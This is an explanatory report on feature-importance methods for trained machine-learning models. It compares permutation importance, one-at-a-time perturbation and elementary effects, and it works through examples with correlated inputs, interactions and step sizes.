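# Permutation, perturbation and gradient-based importance for trained models: how they differ and when their rankings mislead

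## What does it mean to say that a trained model depends on an input?

Feature importance methods score each input of a trained machine-learning model by how much the model depends on it. An input, or feature, is one of the variables the model receives, such as a person's age, a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence. Engineers rank the inputs by score to find faults in models, and scientists do so to decide which genes or measurements to study further.

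This report compares three families of methods. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the data and measures how much the model's error rises. One-at-a-time perturbation changes a single input by a chosen amount, holds the rest fixed and records the change in output or error. Gradient-based importance builds a score from the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes. The three can rank the same model's inputs differently, partly for technical reasons and partly because "depends" can refer to several different quantities.

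### The trained model as a fixed function

A trained model is a function that takes input values and returns a prediction. During training, a learning algorithm searches a large set of candidate functions for one that fits the data. After training, the function is fixed, and anyone with access to it can evaluate it as often as they like.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, follow an imaginary researcher who predicts the maths grades of pupils in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. Her first model has one input, the pupil's grade in Portuguese:

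predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

A pupil with a 15 in Portuguese gets a prediction of about 12.3. The second model is a three-layer neural network that also takes in all the other recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. Unlike the 0.77 in the first model, the network's individual weights have no plain meaning, so anyone who wants to know what the network does with the Portuguese grade has to probe the function as a whole.

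A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. When the outcome is a quantity, the loss is usually squared error. If the pupil above really scored 14, for example, the loss is about 2.7. The model's overall error is its average loss over many pupils. It is fairest to measure this on held-out data, meaning cases the learning algorithm never saw, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its own training set. On held-out pupils, the researcher's straight line had a mean squared error of 16.0 and her network 8.9, so their typical errors were about four and three grade points. The loss also shapes what a model learns. The best possible predictor returns the average outcome for pupils with the given inputs under squared error, and the median under absolute error.

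Importance scores can be local or global. A local score concerns one prediction, for instance how much one pupil's Portuguese grade mattered to that pupil's predicted 12.3. A global score summarises the model over a whole dataset. If a function never responds to an input, its slope in that input is zero everywhere, but a zero slope at a single point does not show that the function ignores the input. For example, *x*² is flat at zero and slopes everywhere else. Averaging local slopes into a global score can also hide a dependence, because slopes of +2 and −2 cancel unless one takes absolute values first.

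### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Someone who checks a bank's credit model wants to know which inputs that particular model uses. A biologist who has trained a model on gene activity wants to know which genes carry information about a patient's response to a drug, and would accept any other model that predicts as well. Freiesleben and colleagues call these goals model audit and scientific inference, and they attribute much of the controversy over importance methods to confusion between the two. The auditor starts out sceptical of the model, whereas the scientist has to trust it before learning anything from it. The auditor may also care how the model behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer to call the auditor's quantity "model reliance" rather than "importance",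 which seems the better term.

The two goals call for different answers as soon as two inputs carry the same information. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the barest possible case. Let *x*₂ be an exact copy of *x*₁, like the readings of two perfect thermometers in one room, and let the outcome equal that shared value. Then all of these functions predict perfectly:

- *f* = *x*₁
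- *f* = *x*₂
- *f* = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂

Suppose two thermometers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always agree, and the outcome equals their shared reading. Then *x*₁ predicts the outcome perfectly, and so does 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ or any other weighted sum whose weights add up to one. These functions differ only where the thermometers disagree, which never happens, so held-out data cannot distinguish them. If training settles on *f* = *x*₁, the model ignores *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ doesn't change the predictions and the slope in *x*₂ is zero, and an auditor should report that. But a scientist would be wrong to conclude that the second thermometer is uninformative, because *x*₂ predicts the outcome perfectly on its own.

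Real copies are rarely exact, but the effect persists with some noise. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, simulated 10,000 cases in which one input, X4, was a noisy copy of another, X3, and the outcome depended on X4 and a further input, X5. Permutation importance identified X4 and X5 but missed X3, although X3 alone provides a good deal of information about the outcome. The likely reason is that the models relied on X4.

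The same simulation also produced the opposite mistake. Two more inputs, X1 and its near-copy X2, had no connection with the outcome, but the fitted linear model contained the terms 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂, which cancel as long as the two inputs move together. Shuffling either input breaks the cancellation and increases the loss, so both look relevant. This is correct for an audit of the model, since the function does contain those terms, but it would be wrong to conclude that either input is related to the outcome in the world. The mistake occurred even though the linear model explained 99.7% of the variance in held-out data.

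Statisticians have names for the two quantities. Extrinsic importance belongs to a fitted model. Intrinsic importance belongs to the population the data came from, and *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines it through how well one could possibly predict with the input available, whatever the algorithm. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, worked out when the two agree for one kind of measure, which compares the loss of a fitted model with the loss of a counterpart fitted without the input. Under squared error the extrinsic score minus the intrinsic one equals

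(distance of the counterpart from the best possible model without the input) − (distance of the full model from the best possible model with it)

where "distance" means the average squared difference between predictions. Both terms shrink as the fitted models improve, so with enough data and a suitable algorithm the gap closes.

That reassurance holds only if the counterpart can use substitutes for the missing input. A score computed from a single fixed function has no counterpart to compare with. The thermometer model *f* = *x*₁ already predicts as well as any model can. Shuffling still assigns all the importance to *x*₁, even though a new model trained without *x*₁ would predict just as well.

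### Marginal and conditional distributions

Most of the problems so far come from inputs that vary together, as height and weight do among adults. Describing these problems precisely requires two terms from probability. The marginal distribution of weight is the spread of weight among all adults, ignoring height. The conditional distribution of weight given height is the spread of weight among adults of a particular height.

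A weight can be fairly ordinary in the marginal distribution but very rare among people of a given height. Suppose, using made-up but plausible figures, that weight averages 75 kg with a standard deviation of 15, height averages 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10, both follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.5. Weight then averages 90 kg among people 190 cm tall and 60 kg among people 150 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 13 in each group. A weight of 105 kg is two standard deviations above the overall average, but about three and a half above the average for someone 150 cm tall. Plain shuffling draws from the marginal distribution, so it can assign that weight to that person. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives a similar example, in which shuffling pregnancy status in medical records produces pregnant men.

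The words "marginal" and "conditional" also describe two ways an input can be informative. An input has a marginal association with the outcome if knowing it alone improves the prediction, and a conditional association if knowing it still helps once the other inputs are known. Ewald and colleagues use the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor would look at marginal association to find which biomarkers have any connection with the disease, and at conditional association to decide whether the clinic can stop measuring one of them without losing accuracy.

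Neither kind of association implies the other. The second thermometer has a perfect marginal association with the outcome but no conditional association. The reverse is true of the switches in a hallway that has one at each end, where flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the position of one doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but the positions of both determine it.

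Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how the choice of distribution changes a real model's scores. Using US health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The data also included body mass index, which they left out of the model. They then computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among inputs by averaging what each input adds over every possible order in which the inputs become known, with the unknown inputs filled in at each step. When the fill-in values were chosen without regard to the known inputs, body mass index scored zero. When they were typical values given the known inputs, body mass index received some of the credit and the other inputs lost some of theirs, because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference.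 Zero is the right score for what the function uses, while the non-zero score reflects what body mass index would reveal about the function's output.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general, and they ran one experiment for each purpose. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants reset up to ten of their highest-ranked inputs to the average to try to lower the default risk a model assigned them. Following the rankings from the version that ignored correlations lowered the risk far more. This was nearly inevitable, because for a linear model that version's score equals the change such a reset produces. In the second experiment, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that accounted for correlations recovered more of the true genes at each position in the ranking. The fitted model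 tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group, and only this version also gave importance to the genes the model had left out.

### Why a ranking needs a stated target

A ranking can be wrong only about the particular quantity it is meant to measure. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, describes a model that classifies breast tumours with about 97% accuracy on test data, yet permutation importance shows none of its inputs as important. The scores are a fair account of how little this model's accuracy changes when one measurement at a time becomes useless, since the other measurements carry much the same information. It would be wrong to conclude that none of the measurements is informative about the tumour.

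Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, place a third target, the learning algorithm, between audit and inference. It concerns how much models of this type rely on an input, over the many training sets one might have drawn. This matters in practice because one trained model can be a poor guide to others of its type. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model with two correlated inputs, annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining it with a new random seed can change which input ranks first, and each does so about half the time. Each ranking may accurately describe the model it came from, but the order in any single run is close to chance, so it is weak evidence of what such models generally rely on.

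Ewald and colleagues point out that no importance score can reveal more than one type of association at a time. A test by Raskutti and colleagues supports this. They generated data with pairs of nearly identical inputs, in which the true function used both members of each pair, and applied the methods to that function to rule out errors from a badly fitted model. Permutation importance and a gradient-based method gave high scores to both members. Refitting, which trains a new model without the input and compares the losses, gave both low scores because the new model could use the other member of the pair instead. These results are consistent, since the function uses both inputs but a model needs only one of them to predict well. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that a method should be judged against the notion of relevance it is meant to capture.

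A usable target specifies the model or population, the change made to the input, and the loss or output measured. One example is the rise in a particular credit model's squared error on held-out applicants when income is shuffled. Another is the accuracy that the best possible model would lose if lenders could not see income. Too little data or a poor approximation can make a ranking miss either target, and one can then say by how much.

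Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from the main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, though this figure is approximate because the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of its answers. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who could each name several goals. Of these, 58.8% had wanted to understand patterns in data and 52.9% to debug a model. Together they had used 16 different techniques for scoring inputs, and their most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented.

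## How does permutation importance work, and what does it measure?

Permutation importance needs only a trained model and a table of cases with known outcomes. It shuffles the values in a column. Shuffling the age column, for example, randomly reassigns the ages among the people in the table.

### From random forests to any model

Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced the method for one type of model. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases into classes through a series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs. The algorithm grows each tree on its own training set, which it draws at random from the original cases with replacement. Some cases therefore appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. These missing cases are "out of bag" for that tree and serve as its held-out data, so the analyst doesn't need a separate test set. Breiman scores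 an input as follows:

1. After growing a tree, shuffle the input's values among the tree's out-of-bag cases and leave the other inputs alone.
2. Run the altered cases through the tree and record the class it predicts for each.
3. Once the forest is complete, take the most common recorded class for each case as the forest's prediction.
4. Compare these predictions with the true classes, and report the percentage by which the error rate exceeds the ordinary out-of-bag error rate.

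In one of Breiman's examples, a random forest predicts the party of 435 US congressmen from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A new forest trained on that vote alone misclassified 4.3% of test cases, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

In a second example, on diabetes, the scores were a worse guide to choosing inputs. Input 2 ranked first, followed by inputs 8 and 6. A forest with only input 2 had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding input 8 reduced this to 29.4%, whereas adding the lower-ranked input 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributes this to input 8 carrying some of the same information as input 2. A forest tends to use overlapping inputs about equally often, so both can score well even if the second adds little to the first.

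Nothing about the idea requires trees. Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of the inputs to each tree, so their version works for any function that returns predictions. The usual formula is

importance of input *j* = (average loss after shuffling input *j*) − (average loss before)

In the straight-line model of maths grades, suppose the shuffle replaces the 15 in Portuguese of the pupil whose loss was 2.7 with someone else's 8. The prediction drops to about 7.0 and the loss rises to about 50. Other pupils' losses may fall, because a wrong grade sometimes produces a better prediction by chance. The importance score is the average change in loss over all the pupils.

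Fisher and colleagues' model reliance expresses the same comparison as a ratio, dividing the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. They note that the difference works equally well. Within one model, both measures always rank the inputs the same way, because they compare every input's shuffled loss with the same starting loss. They can disagree between models. If shuffling an input adds 8 to the squared error of both grade models, the difference is 8 for each, but the ratio is 1.5 for the straight line, whose error starts at 16.0, and 1.9 for the network, whose error starts at 8.9.

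Ratios below 1 (or negative differences) are also possible. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions rise with an input when the outcome actually falls with it. Shuffling that input improves the predictions, because random values produce smaller errors than real values used in the wrong direction.

### Repeated shuffles

A single shuffle is one of many pairings, so the score varies from one shuffle to the next. Fisher and colleagues remove this variation by averaging over all *n*(*n* − 1) ways of combining one case's value of the input with a different case's outcome and remaining inputs, where *n* is the number of cases. They exclude pairing a case with itself, which reproduces the original data. An ordinary shuffle returns a value to its own case about once per shuffle on average, so its expected score is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the score they calculate. The difference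 is negligible for large datasets.

Computing the full average for 10,000 cases takes about 100 million predictions per input, compared with 10,000 for one shuffle. To reduce this number, Fisher and colleagues suggest splitting the data into halves and swapping the input's values between them. Most software instead repeats the shuffle several times and reports the mean and the spread.

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page of the library's user guide, shows this for a nearly ordinary linear regression on another diabetes dataset. The scores there are falls in *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, so they equal the rise in squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. Over 30 shuffles on held-out patients, a blood measurement called s5 averaged 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050, and body mass index averaged 0.176 with a standard deviation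 of 0.048. If those averages are right and the scores follow bell curves, a single shuffle of each would put body mass index first about one time in three. Averaging 30 shuffles cuts that to about one in 70.

More shuffling doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of held-out patients or the random seed used in training, so changing either might still reverse the order.

### The score of a linear model

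For a linear model under squared error, one can work out the score exactly. Let *b* be the input's coefficient and *r* the residual, meaning the actual outcome minus the prediction. Replacing the value *x* with another case's value *x*′ changes the residual to *r* + *b*(*x* − *x*′), so the loss changes by

(*r* + *b*(*x* − *x*′))² − *r*² = *b*²(*x* − *x*′)² + 2*rb*(*x* − *x*′)

Now average over the cases and over all possible shuffles. Since *x* and *x*′ are two separate draws from the same distribution, the average of (*x* − *x*′)² is twice the variance of the input. The last term averages to zero if the analyst fitted the model by least squares and scores it on its training data, because least-squares residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with every input. This leaves

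expected score = 2 × *b*² × (variance of the input)

Hooker and colleagues prove this theorem for the total over all cases, and dividing by the number of cases gives the version above. The correlations between inputs don't appear in the formula because permuting changes only one input, so the other inputs' contributions to the prediction stay the same.

The factor of 2 arises because a random value is worse than no information. Setting the input to its average for everyone would raise the squared error by only *b*² times the variance. Shuffling raises it by twice that amount because the model uses each wrong value as if it were right.

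Hooker and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with ten inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. The coefficients ranged from 0 to 1.5. An input with a coefficient of 1 should score 2/12, or 0.167, and the input with a coefficient of 1.5 should score 0.375. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the same values as the correct scores when the inputs are independent. When Hooker and colleagues raised the correlation between the first two inputs to 0.9, their fitted linear models still ranked the inputs in the same order.

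Correlated inputs can still produce scores that look strange. In Ewald and colleagues' example, the terms 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂ nearly cancel because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are near-copies, yet by the formula each input scores about 0.26 times its variance.

Changing an input's units doesn't change its score. Converting heights from metres to centimetres divides the squared coefficient by 10,000 and multiplies the variance by 10,000, so the two changes cancel. The score does depend on how much the input varies in the data, so an input with a large coefficient scores close to zero if almost everyone has the same value.

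The scores also don't add up to the model's accuracy. In the scikit-learn example, the four inputs with the clearest scores total 0.524, but the model explains only 0.356 of the variance. If the inputs were independent and the formula held exactly, the scores for all inputs would add up to twice the *R*².

### Training data and held-out data

The derivation above relied on residuals from the training data. Fisher and colleagues give a formula for a linear model with any coefficients, on any data, which one can rearrange as

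expected score = 2*b*² × (variance of the input) + 2*b* × (covariance of the input with the residual)

The covariance is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

Suppose someone adds a column of random numbers to the inputs. By chance, the column will correlate slightly with the outcome in the training data, so least squares will give it a small coefficient. On the training data, the second term is zero and the column gets a positive score. On new data, the column is unrelated to the outcome, so the model's use of it only adds error. The second term then exactly cancels the first, and the expected score is zero. This also follows without the formula, because shuffling cannot make the column any more random.

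In ordinary linear regression, an irrelevant input gets only a small importance score on training data, about 2/*n* times the variance of the noise in the outcome, where *n* is the number of training cases. With 100 cases, that is 2% of the noise variance. The score may be much higher in a flexible model that can memorise individual cases. The scikit-learn documentation therefore recommends using held-out data to find which inputs help a model generalise, and describes inputs that score well only on training data as a possible cause of overfitting.

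Fisher and colleagues are less strict about scoring on separate data. They prove a bound on the error of the scores that holds for every model in a class at once, including the one selected by training. This makes it feasible to train and score on the same data if the sample is large and the class of models is simple enough. The result fits the linear case, where the false score shrinks as the data grow, but it helps little with a deep network trained on a few hundred patients.

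An input with a held-out score of zero can still affect the model's predictions. In the example, changing a value in the random column would change the predictions, but the score is zero because the column's real values make the model neither more nor less accurate than shuffled ones. An auditor who wants to know whether an input affects the predictions at all has to measure the change in the output directly.

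### The total index

The total index does this. It is half the mean squared change in a model's output when one input is redrawn at random and the others stay fixed:

total index of input *j* = ½ × average of (output after redrawing input *j* − original output)²

The index comes from the study of computer simulations, where engineers want to know which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in the output. When the inputs are independent, the index equals the average variance that would remain in the output if every input except this one were known. The factor of one half is needed because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, as in the linear case.

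Borgonovo and colleagues prove that permutation importance equals twice the total index when the inputs are independent, the loss is squared error and the predictor is perfect. A perfect predictor has no loss before shuffling. After shuffling, its error on each case is the difference between the new output and the old one, so its average loss is the mean squared change in output, which is twice the index. For a linear model with independent inputs, the total index is *b*² times the input's variance, which agrees with the earlier formula.

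It is enough for the model to return the true average outcome for each combination of inputs, even if unpredictable noise in the outcome keeps its predictions from being perfect. The noise adds the same amount to the loss before and after shuffling, so it cancels out when we take the difference.

This result also connects shuffling with refitting. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that under squared error the total index has several equivalent forms. One is the difference in loss between the best possible model without the input and the best possible model with it. So when inputs are independent, shuffling an input of the best possible model raises the loss by exactly twice as much as refitting without that input. The two methods then rank the inputs identically, and an auditor and a scientist would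 agree. This agreement depends on the inputs being independent. When they are correlated, it also matters whether the redrawn value comes from the marginal or the conditional distribution.

### Interactions count for every input involved

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The simplest case is a model that multiplies them, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts perfectly. Shuffling replaces *x*₁ with another value, *x*₁′, and changes the output by (*x*₁′ − *x*₁)*x*₂. The average of (*x*₁′ − *x*₁)² is 2 and the average of *x*₂² is 1, so *x*₁ scores 2. By symmetry, *x*₂ also scores 2.

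The variance of the output is only 1, and each input has a total index of 1, as though it accounted for all of the variance alone. In a sense it does, because an error in either factor makes the product useless. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives the same two scores, so nobody could tell it from the product by the scores alone, even though its output has a variance of 2, half of it from each input.

Shuffling both inputs together distinguishes the product from the sum. If each case receives the *x*₁ and *x*₂ of another case as a pair, the product scores 2, half the total of its individual scores, while the sum scores 4, the same as its total. *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) describes the same pattern in simulations with independent inputs. A group's score equalled the total of its members' scores when the true function was a sum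 of separate terms, and differed from it otherwise.

Double counting can change a ranking. Adding a third independent input of the same kind, so that *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.9*x*₃, gives scores of 2, 2 and 1.62, which puts *x*₃ last. But *x*₃'s term contributes 0.81 to the output's variance, while the product contributes 1. Splitting the product's variance equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂ would give them 0.5 each and put *x*₃ first. The permutation ranking is right for deciding which single measurement to protect from errors, since losing *x*₁ would ruin the whole product. Someone dividing credit for the model's accuracy among the inputs would want the ranking that splits the variance.

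A medical treatment's effect can depend on a patient's characteristics. Fisher and colleagues derive the permutation importance of a yes-or-no treatment in the best possible model, assuming that patients with the same characteristics are comparable whether or not they were treated. Suppose half of the patients, chosen at random, receive a drug that adds one point to a health score for half of people and subtracts one for the rest, and the other inputs predict who benefits. The drug's average effect is zero, but its importance is 0.5, the same as for a drug that adds one point for everybody. If 99% of patients receive the drug, the importance drops to 0.02 in both cases, because shuffling rarely changes a patient's recorded treatment.

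### What a low score can rule out

Permutation importance can detect inputs that have no marginal association with the outcome but affect it through an interaction. For example, when a hallway light has a switch at each end, whether the light is on depends on the positions of both switches. If a model predicts the light perfectly, shuffling the recorded positions of one switch reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

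Researchers disagree about what the score measures. Ewald and colleagues argue that permutation importance is suited at most to finding marginal associations, since the shuffle breaks the input's link with the other inputs as well as with the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best possible predictor does not depend on any input that adds nothing once the others are known. They prove that, if the noise in the outcome is additive and no input is an exact function of the others, an input's score under this predictor is zero exactly when it has no association with the outcome given the other inputs.

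The theorem is convincing for the ideal predictor, but a real model may still use useless inputs, as the terms 0.36*x*₁ − 0.36*x*₂ show. For fitted models, Reyero Lobo and colleagues must also assume that the response to useless inputs fades away as the training data grow. They know of no fully valid statistical test for whether a permutation score is above zero, and report that a standard *t*-test produces too many false positives when inputs are highly correlated.

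Conversely, an informative input can score low if the model is poor. In the extreme case, a model that returns the same number for everyone gives every input a score of zero. Or suppose that *x* follows the standard normal distribution and the outcome is *x*², so that *x* determines the outcome completely. The best straight line through these data is flat, because the outcome rises equally on both sides of zero. *x* therefore scores 0 in a linear model, but 4 in a model that has learned the curve.

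*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) distinguishes two scores. The theoretical score, for the ideal predictor, depends only on the distribution of the data, whereas the measured score also depends strongly on the learning algorithm. For this reason, scikit-learn's documentation advises checking a model's accuracy on held-out data before calculating any importances. The model in its diabetes example explains barely a third of the variance, so an input with a low score there could still be valuable to a better model.

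The model doesn't have to be extremely accurate, though. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input simulation with independent inputs, their random forests explained about 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 99% for the linear models and neural networks. The scores from all three types of model still corresponded to the correct values.

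## What does changing one input at a time show, and what does it miss?

One-at-a-time perturbation replaces the random shuffle with a change that the analyst chooses. The simplest version is

score of input *j* = (output after changing input *j*) − (output before)

Changing one input at a time takes two predictions, gives the direction of the effect as well as its size, and works for a single case. But the analyst has to decide how far to move the input, where to start from, and whether to record the output or the error. *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index* ranks financial ratios this way and identifies the range of the changes and the measure of the response as the crucial issues.

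### The size of the step

Suppose a linear model predicts a household's daily electricity use in kilowatt-hours (the figures are invented):

predicted use = 30 − 0.5 × (outdoor temperature in °C) + 3 × (number of people)

The average household has 2.5 people (standard deviation 1.2) and an outdoor temperature of 10 °C (standard deviation 8 °C). The sizes of the changes in output, starting from that household, are as follows.

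| Step | Temperature | People | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit (°C) | 0.5 | 3.0 | People |
| 10% (°C) | 0.5 | 0.75 | People |
| 10% (°F) | 1.4 | 0.75 | Temperature |
| One standard deviation | 4.0 | 3.6 | Temperature |

Changing each input by one unit can mean comparing the effect of one more degree with that of one more person, and the two have no common measure. If each input is changed by a percentage instead, the size of the change depends on where the scale has its zero. Ten per cent of 10 °C is 1 °C, but the same temperature is 50 °F, and ten per cent of that is 5 °F, or 2.8 °C. An input equal to zero doesn't change at all.

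A step of one standard deviation gives the same ranking in any unit. For a linear model with independent inputs, the square of the resulting change equals the total index. But the size of the step depends on which households are in the data, and no household can gain 1.2 people. The right step depends on the purpose. A family expecting a baby needs the effect of one more person, while a standard deviation is more useful to a power company planning for ordinary variation. *The artificial neural network approach based on uniform design*, on producing the antifungal compound iturin A, uses standard deviations. It starts from the mean values, makes 30 random changes to one input within one standard deviation, and measures the spread of the outputs.

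In a linear model, doubling every step doubles every score, so the ranking doesn't change. In other models, the ranking can depend on the step size. A decision tree's output, for example, changes only when an input crosses one of the tree's splits. Suppose a tree lowers an applicant's predicted default risk by ten percentage points if income is above £30,000, and raises it by two points if the applicant has defaulted before. Incomes are spread evenly between £10,000 and £60,000. Raising each income by £500 moves only 1% of applicants across the split and leaves the other predictions unchanged, so the average change is 0.1 points. Switching the record of past default changes every prediction by two points, so past default ranks first. With a £20,000 rise, 40% of applicants cross the split, the average change is four points, and income ranks first.

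The direction of the change also matters. For someone who earns £35,000, no increase changes the prediction, but a cut of £6,000 changes it by ten points.

### Recording the output or the error

Recording the error requires known outcomes, but recording the output does not. In a single case, changing an input can move the output while reducing the error. For the pupil with a 15 in Portuguese, the model predicted a maths grade of 12.3, and the true grade was 14. Raising the 15 to a 17 raises the prediction to 13.9. The output moves by about 1.5 points, but the loss falls from 2.7 to almost nothing because the altered grade happens to give a better prediction.

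Such accidents tend to cancel over many cases. In a linear model whose residuals average zero, changing an input by a fixed step raises the mean squared error by the square of the change in output, by the same algebra as for shuffling. Ranking inputs by the change in error then gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the change in output.

Ecologists began using an error-based version, the "Perturb" method, for small neural networks around 2000. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) describe it in *NeuralSens* as adding random noise to each input in turn, holding the others constant, and ranking the inputs by the change in error. *Unsupervised learning for structure detection in plastically deformed crystals* (2022) applies a variant that uses a fixed increase instead of random noise to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. The error is measured by comparing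 the network's output with the original inputs.

Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues (2018), in *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy*, used the noise version on a network that predicts whether a freshwater fish, the triotto, lives at a site in north-eastern Italy. The network's inputs were 20 environmental measurements and the estimated probabilities that two other species, bleak and rudd, were present. The researchers scaled the environmental inputs to between 0 and 1, added noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to one input at a time, and recorded the percentage rise in mean squared error on test data. The two fish probabilities ranked above every environmental measurement.

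Scaling removes the units but doesn't make the steps equally realistic. The area of land that drains to each site ranged from 0.34 to 3,274 square kilometres, and half the samples came from areas below 20. If the scaling maps the smallest observed value to 0 and the largest to 1, the noise can add or subtract up to 982 square kilometres, which would give those smaller catchments a negative area nearly half the time. The same noise changes acidity by at most 1.1 pH units, which is far more realistic. In a linear model, this noise raises the squared error by 0.03*b*² whatever the spread of the input, where *b* is the coefficient on the scaled input. An input that barely varies across real sites can therefore score as high as one that varies widely. Skewed inputs like these are a reason to check the noise against the data. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek found the Perturb method's results unstable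 in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, though skewed inputs may not be the reason.

### A single starting point

The profile method, a close relative of the Perturb method, produces a curve instead of a score. Franceschini and colleagues varied each input across its range while holding all the others at their minimum, then at three intermediate levels, then at their maximum. Some of these combinations are impossible. Five of the inputs are the percentages of the river bed covered by boulders, pebbles, gravel, sand and silt, which add up to 0% when all are at their minimum and 476% when all are at their maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues count it as a weakness that the method uses scenarios not found in the data, and mention a variant that starts from the centres of clusters in the data.

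Changing one input at a time can leave most of the input space unexplored, even from a realistic starting point. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric argument for this, which *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) restates with the numbers. If three inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, every possible case is a point in a cube. Moving one input at a time by ½ in either direction from the centre leads to the middle of each face, never to a corner. These end points lie on a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. In ten dimensions, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube, and the moves cover only ten lines that cross at its centre.

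Changing one input at a time tells us about the whole cube if the lines through the base point predict the output away from them. This is a better test than volume, since any finite number of model runs fills none of the cube. The lines predict the output elsewhere if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, because they then trace out every curve in full. They fail to predict it when inputs interact. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ with a base point of (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at zero, however large the step. Analysts seldom know in advance that a model has no interactions, so the argument against changing one input at a time is persuasive even though the percentage overstates it.

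Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 that analysed mathematical models in 19 fields, and judged that 42% failed to explore the inputs properly. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) write in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that local approaches still dominate practically every discipline. They give the example of planning problems in which the best plan changes only when several inputs change together.

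Repeating the procedure from many starting points largely avoids the objection, and Saltelli and colleagues themselves count such designs as global. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, a step in *x*₁ changes *f* from any starting point where *x*₂ isn't zero. The Perturb method also uses many starting points, one for each case in the test set.

### Elementary effects

The statistician Max Morris designed a method of this kind in 1991 for models with many inputs or slow running times. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe and revise it. Each input has a 0-to-1 scale that follows its own distribution, so a step covers a share of the distribution instead of a share of the range. This reduces the trouble with skewed inputs. The elementary effect of an input is

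(output after raising the input by Δ − output before) / Δ

The method proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each scale into *p* equally spaced levels, and set Δ to *p*/[2(*p* − 1)]. With four levels, Δ is ⅔.
2. Pick a random starting point on the resulting grid.
3. Move every input once, in random order, and run the model after each move without returning to the start.
4. Repeat from new starting points, typically 10 to 50 times.
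5. For each input, calculate the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects.

Each run ends one step and begins the next, so *k* inputs need only *k* + 1 runs per path. Ten paths through a model with 20 inputs take 210 runs.

If an input has a straight-line effect and no interactions, its elementary effects are all the same and their standard deviation is zero. A large standard deviation indicates a curved effect or an interaction, but doesn't distinguish between them. The mean measures overall influence, but positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, if *f* = (*x* − ½)² and *x* has four levels (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1), a step of ⅔ can start only at 0 or ⅓. The first gives an effect of −⅓ and the second +⅓, so the mean is zero even though *x* is the only input. Morris advised looking at the mean and standard deviation together. Campolongo and colleagues instead average the absolute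 values, which gives ⅓ here, to get a single number for ranking.

A long step also helps with decision trees, because with four levels every split lies within at least one of the two possible steps.

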